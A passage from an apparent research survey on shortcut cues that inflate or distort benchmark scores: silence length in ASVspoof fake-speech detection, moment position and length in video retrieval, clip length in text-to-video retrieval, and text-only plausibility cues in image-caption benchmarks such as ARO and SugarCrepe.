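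That baseline's score may come largely from timing. Its balanced accuracy for the top choice is 25.6%. Jayalath and Parker Jones measured 22.3% with the same design on the same listener, and their synthetic signal scored almost as high. The vocabularies and test recordings differ, so this comparison gives only an estimate. Entrants must beat the baseline to win a prize, which puts anyone who avoids the cue at a serious disadvantage. In the timing experiments, isolated decoding scored less than half as high as joint decoding.

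The competition's published rules discourage attempts to infer the hidden labels outside the official procedure and allow the organisers to ask for code, but they do not mention word timing. Submissions closed on 15 October 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 December. Jayalath and Parker Jones list the competition among the projects that use the joint method, but do not say whether its scoring will change. They have released their 200 patient sentences through the software project that also serves the competition, so other teams can now test word decoders on non-overlapping windows.

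## Silence length in tests for fake speech

Length can also raise scores in a benchmark that has no queries or candidates. The ASVspoof challenges, which began in 2015, compare systems that tell real speech from fake. In the 2019 data, real clips tended to begin and end with more silence than fake ones, so a detector could do well by measuring the silence.

### Real and fake clips

ASVspoof began as an effort to protect systems that identify people by voice. Its 2019 "logical access" data contains fakes made with text-to-speech software, which produces speech from written text, and with voice conversion, which changes a real recording to sound like another person. According to *LENS-DF* (2025), the clips last 2 to 10 seconds and cover 107 speakers and 17 methods of making fakes. The real clips are studio recordings.

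Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, count 2,580 real and 22,800 fake clips in the training set, and 7,355 real and 63,882 fake clips in the test set. The two sets share no speakers, and most of the methods used to make the test fakes don't appear in training. A detector therefore can't succeed by memorising voices, but it can still use a cue that many of the methods share.

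### The equal error rate

A detector gives each clip a score for how real it seems, and a threshold turns the scores into decisions. Raising the threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more real clips. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold $\theta$ where the two kinds of error are equally common:

$$EER = P(\text{score} < \theta \mid \text{real}) = P(\text{score} \ge \theta \mid \text{fake})$$

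Suppose five real clips begin with 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 seconds of silence, and five fakes with 0.3, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0 seconds. If the score is the length of the silence, a threshold of 0.2 seconds rejects one real clip in five and accepts one fake in five, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. An EER above 50% means the detector tends to score fakes higher than real clips.

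Like balanced accuracy, the EER weights both classes equally, so a detector that labels every clip fake has an EER of 50%, even though 90% of the ASVspoof test clips are fake.

Fake speech detection differs from retrieval because each clip gets a yes-or-no decision, and chance stays at 50% however many clips there are. In both tasks, only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score in the example would leave the EER at 20%, just as it would leave a ranking of candidates unchanged.

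Detection is more vulnerable than retrieval to a crude cue. In a retrieval pool of 1,000 candidates with only two distinct lengths, a ranker that uses only length has an R@1 of 0.2%. In detection, a classifier that uses only length can get a perfect score if all the real clips have one length and all the fakes have another.

### How well silence alone separates the clips

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that real and fake clips differ in how much silence they contain. They explain that text-to-speech systems usually produce no silence at the start or end, and that developers often trim it from the training recordings because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder. Elabid and Arar later found that the median silence at the start of clips in the test set was 0.77 seconds for real clips and 0.05 seconds for fakes.

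Yuxiang Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* that silence makes up about 40% of a real clip on average. The share was much smaller for most text-to-speech methods but similar for voice conversion, which starts from a real recording and keeps the pauses.

Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the length of the silence at the start of each clip. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.12% on the test set, which is used for published scores, and 31.09% on the development set, which researchers use to tune their systems. The cue was weaker in the development set because fewer of the methods used to fake speech there leave out the silence.

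### What trimming did to full detectors

The same team then trained three larger networks on the sound itself. They compared untouched clips with clips whose opening and closing silence they had trimmed. In a further condition, they cut a random 2.4-second slice from each clip, so that a network could no longer see reliably how long the silence lasted. These are the EERs on the test set:

| Network | Untouched | Trimmed | Random slice | Trimmed, then sliced |
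|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 27.23% | 24.68% | 29.13% |
| CNN | 7.48% | 26.27% | 20.02% | 25.47% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 27.28% | 19.05% | 25.62% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three networks did worse than the small network that received only its length. In a separate run, the error rate of an LSTM trained on untrimmed clips rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when the researchers trimmed only the test clips. The error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when it was trained on trimmed clips. The paper doesn't make clear whether RawNet2's test clips were trimmed too.

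The development set's fakes come from the same six methods as the training fakes, and trimming raised the CNN's EER on this set only from 0.15% to 0.68%. The remaining speech thus contained plenty of evidence about familiar methods. Trimming mostly reduced the CNN's ability to recognise unfamiliar ones, as expected if the CNN had relied on a lack of silence that many text-to-speech systems share.

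Müller and colleagues concluded that detectors trained on this data may classify mainly by the length of the silence. They did not claim that silence is always an illegitimate clue. Recorded silence contains faint background and microphone noise that software may fail to imitate.

### Lost cue or lost evidence

A year later, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, compared twelve network designs on full clips and on random four-second cuts. Cutting the clips raised the average EER on ASVspoof from 9.85% to 18.89%. They inferred that four seconds is too short for a network to extract enough information, and recommended full clips.

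The 2021 experiment suggests another explanation for the fall in performance, since a random cut also hides how long the silence lasted. Fixed windows were a control that removed a length cue in the brain recordings, although here the same operation looked like a loss of information. The fall alone doesn't show whether cutting the clips removed a cue, real evidence or both.

Some individual results count against the simple explanation that shortening clips raises error rates by removing evidence. RawPC, a network that works directly on the sound wave, had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.09% with full clips and 3.07% with four seconds, so four seconds contain enough evidence for a low error rate. Other designs may need more sound to find it, as RawNet2's EER rose from 3.15% to 4.35%.

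The team also tested the detectors on In-the-Wild, a new collection of real and fake recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians gathered from the internet. The average EER was 60.10% with full clips and 67.25% with four-second cuts. Both figures are worse than guessing, so the increase does not add clear evidence that shorter clips contain too little information. Reversing every decision would change the figures to 39.90% and 32.75%, making the shorter clips look better. By Elabid and Arar's count, 61% of the test clips last four seconds or less, so the cut left most of them whole. Much of the change must therefore come from what the detectors learned in training.

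Retraining on trimmed clips doesn't settle the question either. When Yuxiang Zhang and colleagues did this, fakes from end-to-end text-to-speech networks were still much harder to detect than they had been with the silence left in. Detection may have depended only on the length of the silence, but trimming also removes the breathing and small mouth sounds that real silence contains and that such systems reproduce badly.

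### Training and testing in all four combinations

A better test is to train one detector on full clips and another on trimmed clips, then test each on both. Elabid and Arar did this with WavLM, a speech model that they left unchanged while training a small classifier on its internal features. These are the EERs for features from its fourth layer:

| Trained on | Tested on full clips | Tested on trimmed clips |
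|---|---:|---:|
| Full clips | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed clips | 5.37% | 5.99% |

The detector in the second row improves by only 0.6 points when it gets the full clips back, which suggests that trimming did not remove much of the evidence in the speech. The detector in the first row loses 6.3 points when the silence is removed, so most of its loss comes from having learned to depend on the silence.

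However, the second detector couldn't learn from breathing or background noise at the edges of a clip. The comparison therefore separates dependence on silence from loss of speech, but it can't separate the effect of the silence's length from the effect of its contents.

Testing on In-the-Wild, which is outside the benchmark, helps separate the length cue from real evidence because the cue is reversed there. The median opening silence is 0 seconds for real clips and 0.24 seconds for fakes. Trimming both the training and the test clips raised the EER on ASVspoof from 1.48% to 5.99% but lowered it on In-the-Wild from 18.26% to 15.08%. If trimming had removed real evidence, the EER should have risen on both. The improvement at this layer is within the uncertainty from the choice of speakers, but at six of the other layers it exceeds that uncertainty.

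### Adding silence instead of removing it

Researchers can also add silence without changing the speech, so no evidence is lost. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of digital silence to the end of the fake clips only. For a detector trained without trimming, an error score that combines the two kinds of error rose from 0.004 to about 0.18.

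When the researchers added the same silence to the real clips as well, the detector's performance fell by almost the same amount as when they added it only to the fakes. The extra silence made fakes pass as real but didn't make the detector worse at recognizing real clips, as one would expect if it used silence as a sign of real speech. This makes it less likely that the detector failed just because its training data contained no silences this long.

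Rubio and colleagues also trained a detector on clips altered by random trimming, added noise and other changes. Its detection cost rose only from 0.203 to about 0.28. They describe such detectors as fully independent of the shortcut, which seems too strong given that increase. Even on untouched clips, this detector did worse than the first one did after the researchers had manipulated the shortcut to mislead it. The training differed in several ways, so trimming may account for only part of the worse performance.

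### Length and contents of silence

The organisers of the 2021 challenge included a hidden set of clips without pauses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the ten best systems did worse on these clips, and that their performance fell more on text-to-speech than on voice conversion. Both kinds of fakes lost their pauses, but only text-to-speech had pauses of a telltale length, so the larger drop suggests that the systems had relied on pause length.

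The challenge also covered replay attacks, in which a loudspeaker plays a recording of a real person. Replaying a recording doesn't change the length of its pauses, yet removing the pauses made these attacks harder to detect too. This suggests that the contents of the pauses can be useful evidence, though the edited clips were also shorter and less natural. Liu and colleagues agree with Müller and colleagues that the contents of silence may be a legitimate clue to a fake, but that a difference in length caused by how the dataset was built should not be.

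### Why trimming is an imperfect control

Elabid and Arar counted audio as silence if it was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part of the clip, and trimmed it from the edges. A soft click before a pause can stop the trimming early and leave the pause in place. This happened more often with real clips, and a classifier that used only the leftover silence still had an equal error rate (EER) of about 33%.

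A stricter threshold of 15 decibels removes more of the silence but also removes quiet speech. In the test set, it shortened the real clips by a median of 54%. Reporting results at several thresholds is safer than relying on one, because a mild trim can leave some of the silence cue and a harsh one can remove useful evidence.

### ASVspoof 5 and recent detectors

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) dealt with silence in *ASVspoof 5*, the newest dataset in the series, before researchers received the test clips. They used audiobook recordings from about 2,000 speakers and fakes from 32 methods. They identified five possible shortcut cues: the lengths of the opening silence, the closing silence and the whole clip, the peak volume, and the average energy.

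They set every clip to the same peak volume, cut the opening and closing silence at random points, and then kept a random stretch of 4 to 10 seconds. Cutting the silence at random would not be enough alone, since a longer silence would usually still leave a longer remainder. Keeping only a random stretch removes most of that remainder and hides the clip's original length. Afterwards, real and fake clips had nearly identical distributions on all five measures.

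Wang and colleagues processed only the development and test sets this way, leaving the training set unchanged to encourage methods that avoid shortcuts. A detector can still learn the cue, but it no longer helps on the test set. Rubio and colleagues confirmed that silence separates real from fake clips in the training data but hardly does so in the test data. Adding this training data to the 2019 set strengthened the link between silence and real speech, so more data doesn't help if it contains the same cue.

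Two baseline detectors with fixed four-second inputs had equal error rates of 36.04% and 29.12% on the new test set. These aren't directly comparable with the low error rates on the 2019 data, because the new test also has more varied recordings, compressed audio and fakes designed to fool detectors.

Detectors have also improved on recordings from outside the benchmarks since the 2022 comparison. Elabid and Arar cite an EER of 4.94% on In-the-Wild for a system that combines a larger speech model with altered training clips and trims the silence before training. They recommend that studies still using the 2019 data report results both with and without the silence.

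## Position and clip length in video retrieval

In many video benchmarks, a model must find footage that matches a sentence. In moment retrieval, it gets one video and must mark the part that the sentence describes, such as the seconds in which someone opens a door. A model can score well on this task without watching the video by guessing a common position and length. In text-to-video retrieval, the model ranks whole clips, and a learned preference for certain clip lengths has lowered the rank of correct clips.

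### How overlap scoring works

A predicted moment rarely matches the true one exactly, so benchmarks give credit for overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the time that the two moments share by the time they cover together:

$$IoU = \frac{\text{time in both moments}}{\text{time in at least one of them}}$$

R@1 is then the share of queries for which the model's top prediction has an IoU above a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7. Many slightly different predictions count as correct, so the chance score is no longer one divided by the number of candidates.

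Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. Charades-STA has videos of about 30 seconds in which people act out short household scripts, and ActivityNet Captions has YouTube videos of about two minutes. *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (Otani, Nakashima and colleagues, 2020) reports that picking start and end times uniformly at random gives an R@1 of 10.77% on Charades-STA and 13.57% on ActivityNet Captions, at a threshold of 0.5.

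A guess based on where moments usually occur can do much better. Suppose a program answers "0 to 8 seconds" to each of five queries about 30-second videos:

| True moment | Seconds shared | Seconds covered together | IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 9 | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| 0 to 12 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 3 to 11 | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 22 to 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The program scores 60% at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. It needs both the usual position and the usual length to reach these scores. Answering "0 to 2 seconds" or marking the whole video would score 0% at either threshold.

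Otani and colleagues found that moments in Charades-STA tend to start at the beginning of the video and last about a fifth of its length. The verb in the query also helps predict where the moment occurs, since moments described with "open" tend to come at the start and those described with "leave" at the end.

### Baselines that ignore the video

Otani and colleagues built three baselines that never see the video:

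- One samples 100 positions from the distribution of training moments and picks the most probable, whatever the sentence.
- Another does the same with a separate distribution for each of the 50 most frequent verbs, using the first verb in the sentence.
- Blind-TAN reads the whole sentence. It is a copy of 2D-TAN, a network that scores every possible pair of start and end times, with the video features replaced by a learned table that is the same for every video.

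On Charades-STA, the verb baseline beat several published networks that do receive the video, including CTRL, ACRN and ABLR. On ActivityNet Captions, the two simpler baselines did worse than the full networks, but Blind-TAN came close to the best published score. Sentences in that dataset contain 2.2 verbs on average, so a baseline that uses only one verb misses much of the sentence's information.

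The team also recruited people to watch the videos and mark the moments again for a sample of queries, collecting five new answers per query. Against the original Charades-STA answers, a randomly chosen annotator scored 42.8%. SCDM, one of the best networks at the time, had learned patterns in those answers and scored 51.7%.

The order changed when the team counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the new annotations:

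| Predictor | Charades-STA | ActivityNet Captions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verb baseline, no video | 36.5% | 33.5% |
| 2D-TAN | 51.7% | 60.2% |
| SCDM | 59.5% | 50.4% |
| Human annotator | 83.3% | 72.4% |

Accepting several answers as correct makes the task easier for every method, including guessing. Even so, one verb was enough to reach 56% to 71% of the full networks' scores.

### Shuffling the video

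To check whether the full networks relied on the same cue, Otani and colleagues cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them, but left the correct answers unchanged. A model that locates the event in the shuffled video should now be marked wrong.

SCDM's score dropped sharply on Charades-STA but stayed about the same on ActivityNet Captions. 2D-TAN's score hardly changed on either dataset, and 67.9% of its predictions on ActivityNet Captions were exactly the same as before.

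Even where SCDM responded to the shuffling, the start and end of its predictions moved by similar amounts, so the predicted length stayed roughly constant. Otani and colleagues infer that SCDM based its predicted length on the usual pattern.

A network could still use the frames of a shuffled video to recognise, for example, that the whole video shows a single long activity, and the shuffling test would not reveal this. Blind-TAN receives no frames, so its high score on ActivityNet Captions is stronger evidence that the sentence and the usual positions are enough to score well.

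### Moving the moments between training and test

A learned guess works because moments have nearly the same distribution of positions in the training and test sets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, rebuilt both datasets to break this link:

1. They pooled all pairs of sentences and moments, and estimated how common each combination of start and end time was, relative to the length of the video.
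2. They put the rarest fifth into a shifted test set.
3. If a video had moments on both sides of this divide, they moved all of them to the side that held most of them.
4. They divided the remaining videos into a training set, a validation set and an ordinary test set, in which moments have similar positions.

The new versions, Charades-CD and ActivityNet-CD, keep a similar mix of actions in every split. ActivityNet-CD also excludes moments longer than half the video from its shifted test set.

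When moments are long, a very crude guess can score well. In ActivityNet Captions, 40% of sentences describe a moment that covers more than 30% of the video. A program that always marks the whole video therefore scores about 40% at an overlap threshold of 0.3, which many papers used for this dataset.

To reduce such scores, Yuan and colleagues discount each correct prediction by its distance from the true moment. With $p^s$ and $p^e$ for the predicted start and end, and $g^s$ and $g^e$ for the true ones, all as fractions of the video's length, a correct prediction earns

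$$(1 - |p^s - g^s|)\,(1 - |p^e - g^e|)$$

instead of 1. If the true moment is the first 35% of the video, marking the whole video gives an IoU of 0.35, which passes the threshold of 0.3. The end is off by 0.65, so the prediction earns only 0.35. The discount does much less against a well-placed guess. In the five-query example, it lowers the program's score at a threshold of 0.5 from 60% to 55%. Only the new split deals with the position cue itself.

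These are discounted R@1 scores at a threshold of 0.5:

| Method | Charades-CD, ordinary | Charades-CD, shifted | ActivityNet-CD, ordinary | ActivityNet-CD, shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guess from training positions | 16.9% | 5.0% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| CTRL | 29.8% | 30.7% | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| SCDM | 47.4% | 41.6% | 35.2% | 19.1% |
| 2D-TAN | 43.5% | 30.8% | 39.6% | 18.4% |
| DRN | 41.9% | 30.4% | 39.3% | 25.2% |

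SCDM, 2D-TAN and DRN process the whole video and score lower on both shifted sets. CTRL compares each stretch of video with the sentence separately, so it has less access to position. Similarly, a network that processes each brain window separately has no access to the length of the sentence.

SCDM reaches 41.6% on the shifted set of Charades-CD, where the learned guess reaches 5.0%, so it must use information other than position patterns. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods only fit these patterns therefore seems too strong, at least for Charades-CD. 2D-TAN's 30.8% is harder to reconcile with the shuffling test, in which the order of events seemed not to affect it. Yuan and colleagues trained all the networks for a dataset on the same type of video features, which may have made 2D-TAN more responsive to the video.

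Moments in the shifted part of Charades-CD are longer than in the ordinary set, so marking the whole video scores 27.1% there at a threshold of 0.3, up from 10.9%. WSSL, a network trained without the true start and end times, also scored higher on the shifted part, at 23.7% compared with 14.1% on the ordinary set at a threshold of 0.5. Its predictions were nearly always the whole video, the first half or the second half. A model can therefore score well on shifted data by making fixed guesses that happen to suit that data.

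### The position cue in newer models

The split remains in use, for example in *Matching in Context* (2026). Varying where moments occur in the training videos can reduce the dependence on position. In *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025), a method that does this raised R@1 on the shifted part of Charades-CD from 35.9% to 39.9% for 2D-TAN, and from 46.7% to 54.9% for the newer Moment-DETR.

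Models built on large language models also lose points when events move. Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models*, cut clips from Charades-STA videos so that the event fell at a random position:

| Model | R@1, original position | R@1, random position |
|---|---:|---:|
| VTimeLLM | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| TimeSuite | 48.7% | 37.0% |
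| Mr.BLIP | 70.1% | 51.3% |
| UniTime | 73.4% | 63.1% |

Some of this loss may not come from patterns learned on Charades-STA. TimeSuite lost nearly 12 points, even though its 48.7% almost equals the score the same paper gives for it without any training on that dataset. It may have learned a similar preference from other videos, or the cuts may have removed context it needed.

*MomentSeeker* (Yuan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in longer videos, which lasted 20 minutes on average. Models that generate start and end times did better when the answer lay near the start or end of the video. Systems that score ten-second chunks one by one depended less on position.

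Some newer benchmarks include blind tests from the start. On *TimeBlind* (2026), a video question-answering benchmark, GPT-5 scored around chance when given only the question, a single random frame or shuffled frames.

### The usual length of an answer

*TimeLens* (2025) reports a manual check of Charades-STA in which 34.9% of samples had answers with inaccurate start or end times and 20.6% had near-duplicate queries. Its rules also exclude queries such as "ending credits", which reveal where the clip falls in the video. On the corrected answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored open models that had beaten it on the original ones.

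*Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a pattern in moment lengths that can produce such reversals. Charades-STA takes its moments from older action labels, which include a few seconds before and after the action. The median moment length is 7.1 seconds in the benchmark, but 4.2 seconds when annotators recruited by Otani and colleagues mark the moments.

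Xu and colleagues tested what happens when they add two seconds to each side of a prediction. They applied this to the annotators' moments and to those from RELAY, their own system, which has no training on the benchmark. The scores are R@1 at a threshold of 0.5:

| Prediction | Against the benchmark | Against other annotators |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human annotator | 44.0% | 67.2% |
| Human annotator, widened | 73.7% | 51.6% |
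| RELAY | 23.4% | 43.2% |
| RELAY, widened | 65.6% | 57.2% |

The extra seconds raise the human score on the benchmark by 30 points, but other people judge the longer answers to be worse. For RELAY, adding seconds is partly a real correction, because its median prediction lasts 2.9 seconds, which is too short even by the annotators' standard. For a 7.1-second moment, a prediction of that length can reach an IoU of at most 0.41, so it fails even if it lies entirely inside the moment.

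The habit can determine which system scores highest. In a harder version of the task, where the system must also find the right video, widening raised RELAY's score from 11.8% to 21.4%. VideoSearch-R1, which had trained on the benchmark, scored 13.4%, and the same widening lowered its score. Xu and colleagues needed only 20 labelled queries to choose the margin. On ActivityNet Captions, where moments are much longer, widening raised the human score only from 35.1% to 37.6%.

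### Clip length in text-to-video retrieval

When the candidates are whole clips, a network can learn that clips of a certain action tend to be short or long, even though the query is a sentence and has no duration to match.

Sampling the same number of frames from every clip does not hide the clip's length. Eight frames are about a quarter of a second apart in a two-second clip and about two seconds apart in a 16-second clip, so the network receives different input for the same movement. Satar, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Debiasing Frame Length Bias in Text-Video Retrieval via Causal Intervention*, studied what happens when the typical length of an action differs between training and test.

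When clips were grouped by verb and noun, about half the groups in Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of kitchen videos from head-mounted cameras, differed in average length by more than 60 frames between the training and test sets. The test clips were generally longer.

For the query "pick up rubbish", the test clips averaged 306 frames. In the appendix, Satar and colleagues report what happened to the correct clip's rank when they removed either the shortest or the longest training clips for this action:

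| Training clips kept | Number | Average length | Rank of the correct clip | Average length of the top ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 95 | 177 frames | 169 | 147 frames |
| Without the shortest | 43 | 302 frames | 14 | 245 frames |
| Without the longest | 43 | 65 frames | 261 | 131 frames |

Each removal leaves 43 clips, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference. When the training clips were longer, the clips that the network ranked highest were longer too. This result comes from a single query, though, and the short clips may have differed from the long ones in more than length.

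Across the whole dataset, the effect was small. The team removed 2,392 clips, or 3.6% of the data, to bring the average lengths closer together. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which gives partial credit to related clips, so "cut chicken" earns half credit for the query "cut tomato". nDCG rose from 39.15 to 39.44. Removing the same number of clips at random gave 39.06.

The team also examined 60 queries they suspected were affected, and 41 improved. This is weak evidence, because they chose these queries partly because the correct clip ranked below tenth place, and queries chosen for poor results tend to improve after any retraining. The paper also doesn't report how many improved after random removal.

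### What the causal adjustment does

Satar and colleagues wanted to remove only the effect of clip length on the network's representation of the video. They did not discard length altogether, because some actions take longer than others. They used backdoor adjustment, a technique from causal statistics that compares cases within groups that share the same value of a confounding factor and then averages over the groups.

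Here the disturbing factor is length. The researchers divide the training clips into $M$ groups by length, train the same type of network on each group $L_k$, and combine the resulting scores $f_k$ for a video $v$ and a sentence $q$:

$$\text{score}(v, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} P(L_k)\, f_k(v, q)$$

$P(L_k)$ is the share of clips in group $k$. Clips within a group have more similar lengths, so length is less useful for telling them apart during training.

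Using two length groups worked best, raising nDCG from 39.15 to 41.67 on Epic-Kitchens-100, from 49.56 to 51.65 on the cooking dataset YouCook2, and from 60.30 to 62.50 on the general web video collection MSR-VTT. However, the researchers set the boundary between the groups at the average length of the test clips, which a system would not normally know in advance.

Combining two networks often helps even without a causal argument, so the team also tested an ordinary ensemble on Epic-Kitchens-100. The ensemble accounted for only 0.6 of the 2.5-point gain in nDCG, but for 2.4 of the 3.0-point gain in mean average precision, which gives no credit to related clips. The evidence for a specific length effect therefore comes mainly from nDCG. With transformer-based networks, the adjustment added only 0.15 to 0.53 points of nDCG.

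### When a learned habit lowers the score

A network can learn from its training data where moments usually occur or how long clips usually last. Relying on either pattern raises the score if the test data follows the same pattern and lowers it if the pattern changes. For example, relying on the usual positions helps 2D-TAN on the ordinary part of Charades-CD and hurts it on the shifted part.

Correcting a bias should raise a model's score if the bias was causing errors, and lower it if the bias was inflating the benchmark. Satar and colleagues report gains in text-to-video retrieval, so the bias had made these networks miss correct answers, as a preference for short documents did in text-retrieval models. The gains are not evidence that earlier scores were too high.

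Length biases also harm moment retrieval. In *MomentMix Augmentation with Length-Aware DETR for Temporally Robust Moment Retrieval*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that the UVCOM network had a mean average precision of 44.90 on moments of 10 to 30 seconds but only 10.67 on shorter ones. They traced the problem partly to a lack of variety among short training moments. By creating more varied short examples and training parts of the network to specialise in different lengths, they raised the overall score of a related network from 39.84 to 46.61.

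Some of the gap comes from the overlap measure itself. A prediction that has the right length but starts two seconds late has an IoU of 0.88 for a 30-second moment and 0.43 for a five-second one. At a threshold of 0.5, only the prediction for the longer moment counts as correct.

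## Captions that can be ranked without the image

In some image-text benchmarks, a model can pick the right caption without using the image, a weakness like the one Blind-TAN exposed in video retrieval. The cue comes from the wrong captions. Most retrieval benchmarks draw these from a larger collection, so each wrong caption is a true description of some other image. Tests of compositional understanding, the ability to tell which object has which property and who does what to whom, need wrong captions that are much closer to the right one. Researchers make them by altering the right caption, and the alteration can often be detected from the text alone.

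### Altering a true caption

The benchmark ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) was originally meant to remove a different shortcut. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photographs. Most models matched the shuffled captions to the right images almost as well as the originals. A model that recognises a horse and some grass can usually find the right photograph without knowing that the horse is eating the grass.

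In ARO, the candidates for each image are its true caption and altered versions of that caption. In two parts of the benchmark, the altered caption swaps objects or properties, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". These parts contain 23,937 and 28,748 cases with two candidates each, so chance is 50%. The other two parts, COCO-Order and Flickr30k-Order, put the true caption among four reorderings of its words, so chance is 20%.

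A text-only model can choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph, because horses eat grass. Both captions are grammatical and have six words, so the cue is plausibility rather than grammar or length. "The dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog" make a better test, because both describe ordinary scenes.

Other alterations are easier to spot. CREPE, another benchmark from 2022, uses rules to replace words, swap them or add a negation. The resulting captions include "Olives and grape inside a plate" and "There is no background". The altered caption usually reads worse than the true one, because a person wrote the true caption about a real scene, while the rules are applied without regard to sense or grammar. Added words also make the altered caption longer.

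### What text-only models scored

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how well models can pick the correct caption from such cues alone. They used two models that never see the image. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and a small grammar model judges whether a sentence is well formed. Each picks the caption it scores highest. The researchers compared these two models with 17 versions of CLIP, which turns images and captions into embeddings and scores a match by their similarity.

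| Test | Vera | Grammar model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CREPE, replaced words | 43.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, COCO-Order | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, Flickr30k-Order | 63.5% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
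| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Vera by itself beat every CLIP model on nine of the ten tests. Text inference has a similar fault, since a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

Text-only models can score even higher than this. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picks the true caption in 97.4% of COCO-Order cases and 98.4% of Flickr30k-Order cases. Testing a benchmark with a weak text-only baseline can therefore make it seem less vulnerable to this shortcut than it is.

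None of this shows that the CLIP models used the plausibility cue. They mostly scored far below Vera, so they probably made little use of it. A model trained on altered captions is more likely to learn the cue, and Hsieh and colleagues tested this after building a new benchmark.

### Filtering until the text-only models fail

The new benchmark, SugarCrepe, also gives a model one true and one altered caption for each image. Hsieh and colleagues built it in three steps:

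1. ChatGPT rewrote COCO captions by replacing, swapping or adding objects and properties, or by replacing relations, with instructions to keep the result fluent and sensible. For a caption about two bears fighting in the water, a rule had changed "water" to "soda". ChatGPT replaced the bears with a flock of ducks.
2. The researchers checked the new captions against the images and removed any that were still true. If the child on a sofa is a girl, changing "child" to "girl" does not make the caption wrong.
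3. They discarded cases until Vera and the grammar model could no longer tell which caption was true. This is adversarial filtering, which removes test cases that chosen models can solve by a shortcut.

The last step uses the difference between the scores of the true caption $C^{+}$ and the altered caption $C^{-}$. With $V$ for Vera's score and $G$ for the grammar score, each case becomes a point:

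$$\left(V(C^{+}) - V(C^{-}),\; G(C^{+}) - G(C^{-})\right)$$

Both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The researchers divided this square into 100 × 100 cells and paired each cell with the one opposite it through the centre. If one cell held 50 cases and its opposite held 20, they kept all 20 and a random 20 of the 50.

After this filtering, a caption that scores higher than its alternative by a given amount on plausibility and grammar is as likely to be false as true, so even a ranker that combined the two scores would stay at about chance. On the 7,512 remaining cases, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on every type of alteration, and the grammar model scored 50.0%.

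Hsieh and colleagues then returned to training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed fine-tuning CLIP with altered captions as extra wrong answers. Hsieh and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same type of alteration in training and testing:

| Test captions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With altered captions | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replaced words, by rule | 77.1% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
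| Replaced words, SugarCrepe | 84.8% | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Swapped words, by rule | 68.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Swapped words, SugarCrepe | 70.8% | 76.2% | 99.5% |

On replaced words, the special training closed 96% of the gap to human performance with rule-based captions, but only 25% with SugarCrepe. On swapped words, it closed 82% with rule-based captions and 19% with SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize traces the rules left in the captions. This probably explains most of the difference, but SugarCrepe's captions, written by ChatGPT, also differ in style from the training captions, which could weaken a real improvement too.

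### The length cue that the filter missed

The filter balanced plausibility and grammar, but not length. When ChatGPT adds an object or a property, the wrong caption is almost always longer. "A teddy bear next to a stuffed fish" has eight words, and the altered "A teddy bear and a stuffed fish and a robot toy" has eleven.

The same filter couldn't have fixed this, because it works only when a cue is sometimes misleading. It keeps equal numbers of cases where the cue favours the true caption and cases where it favours the false one. If the false caption is always longer, one of these groups is empty, so the filter would discard every case.

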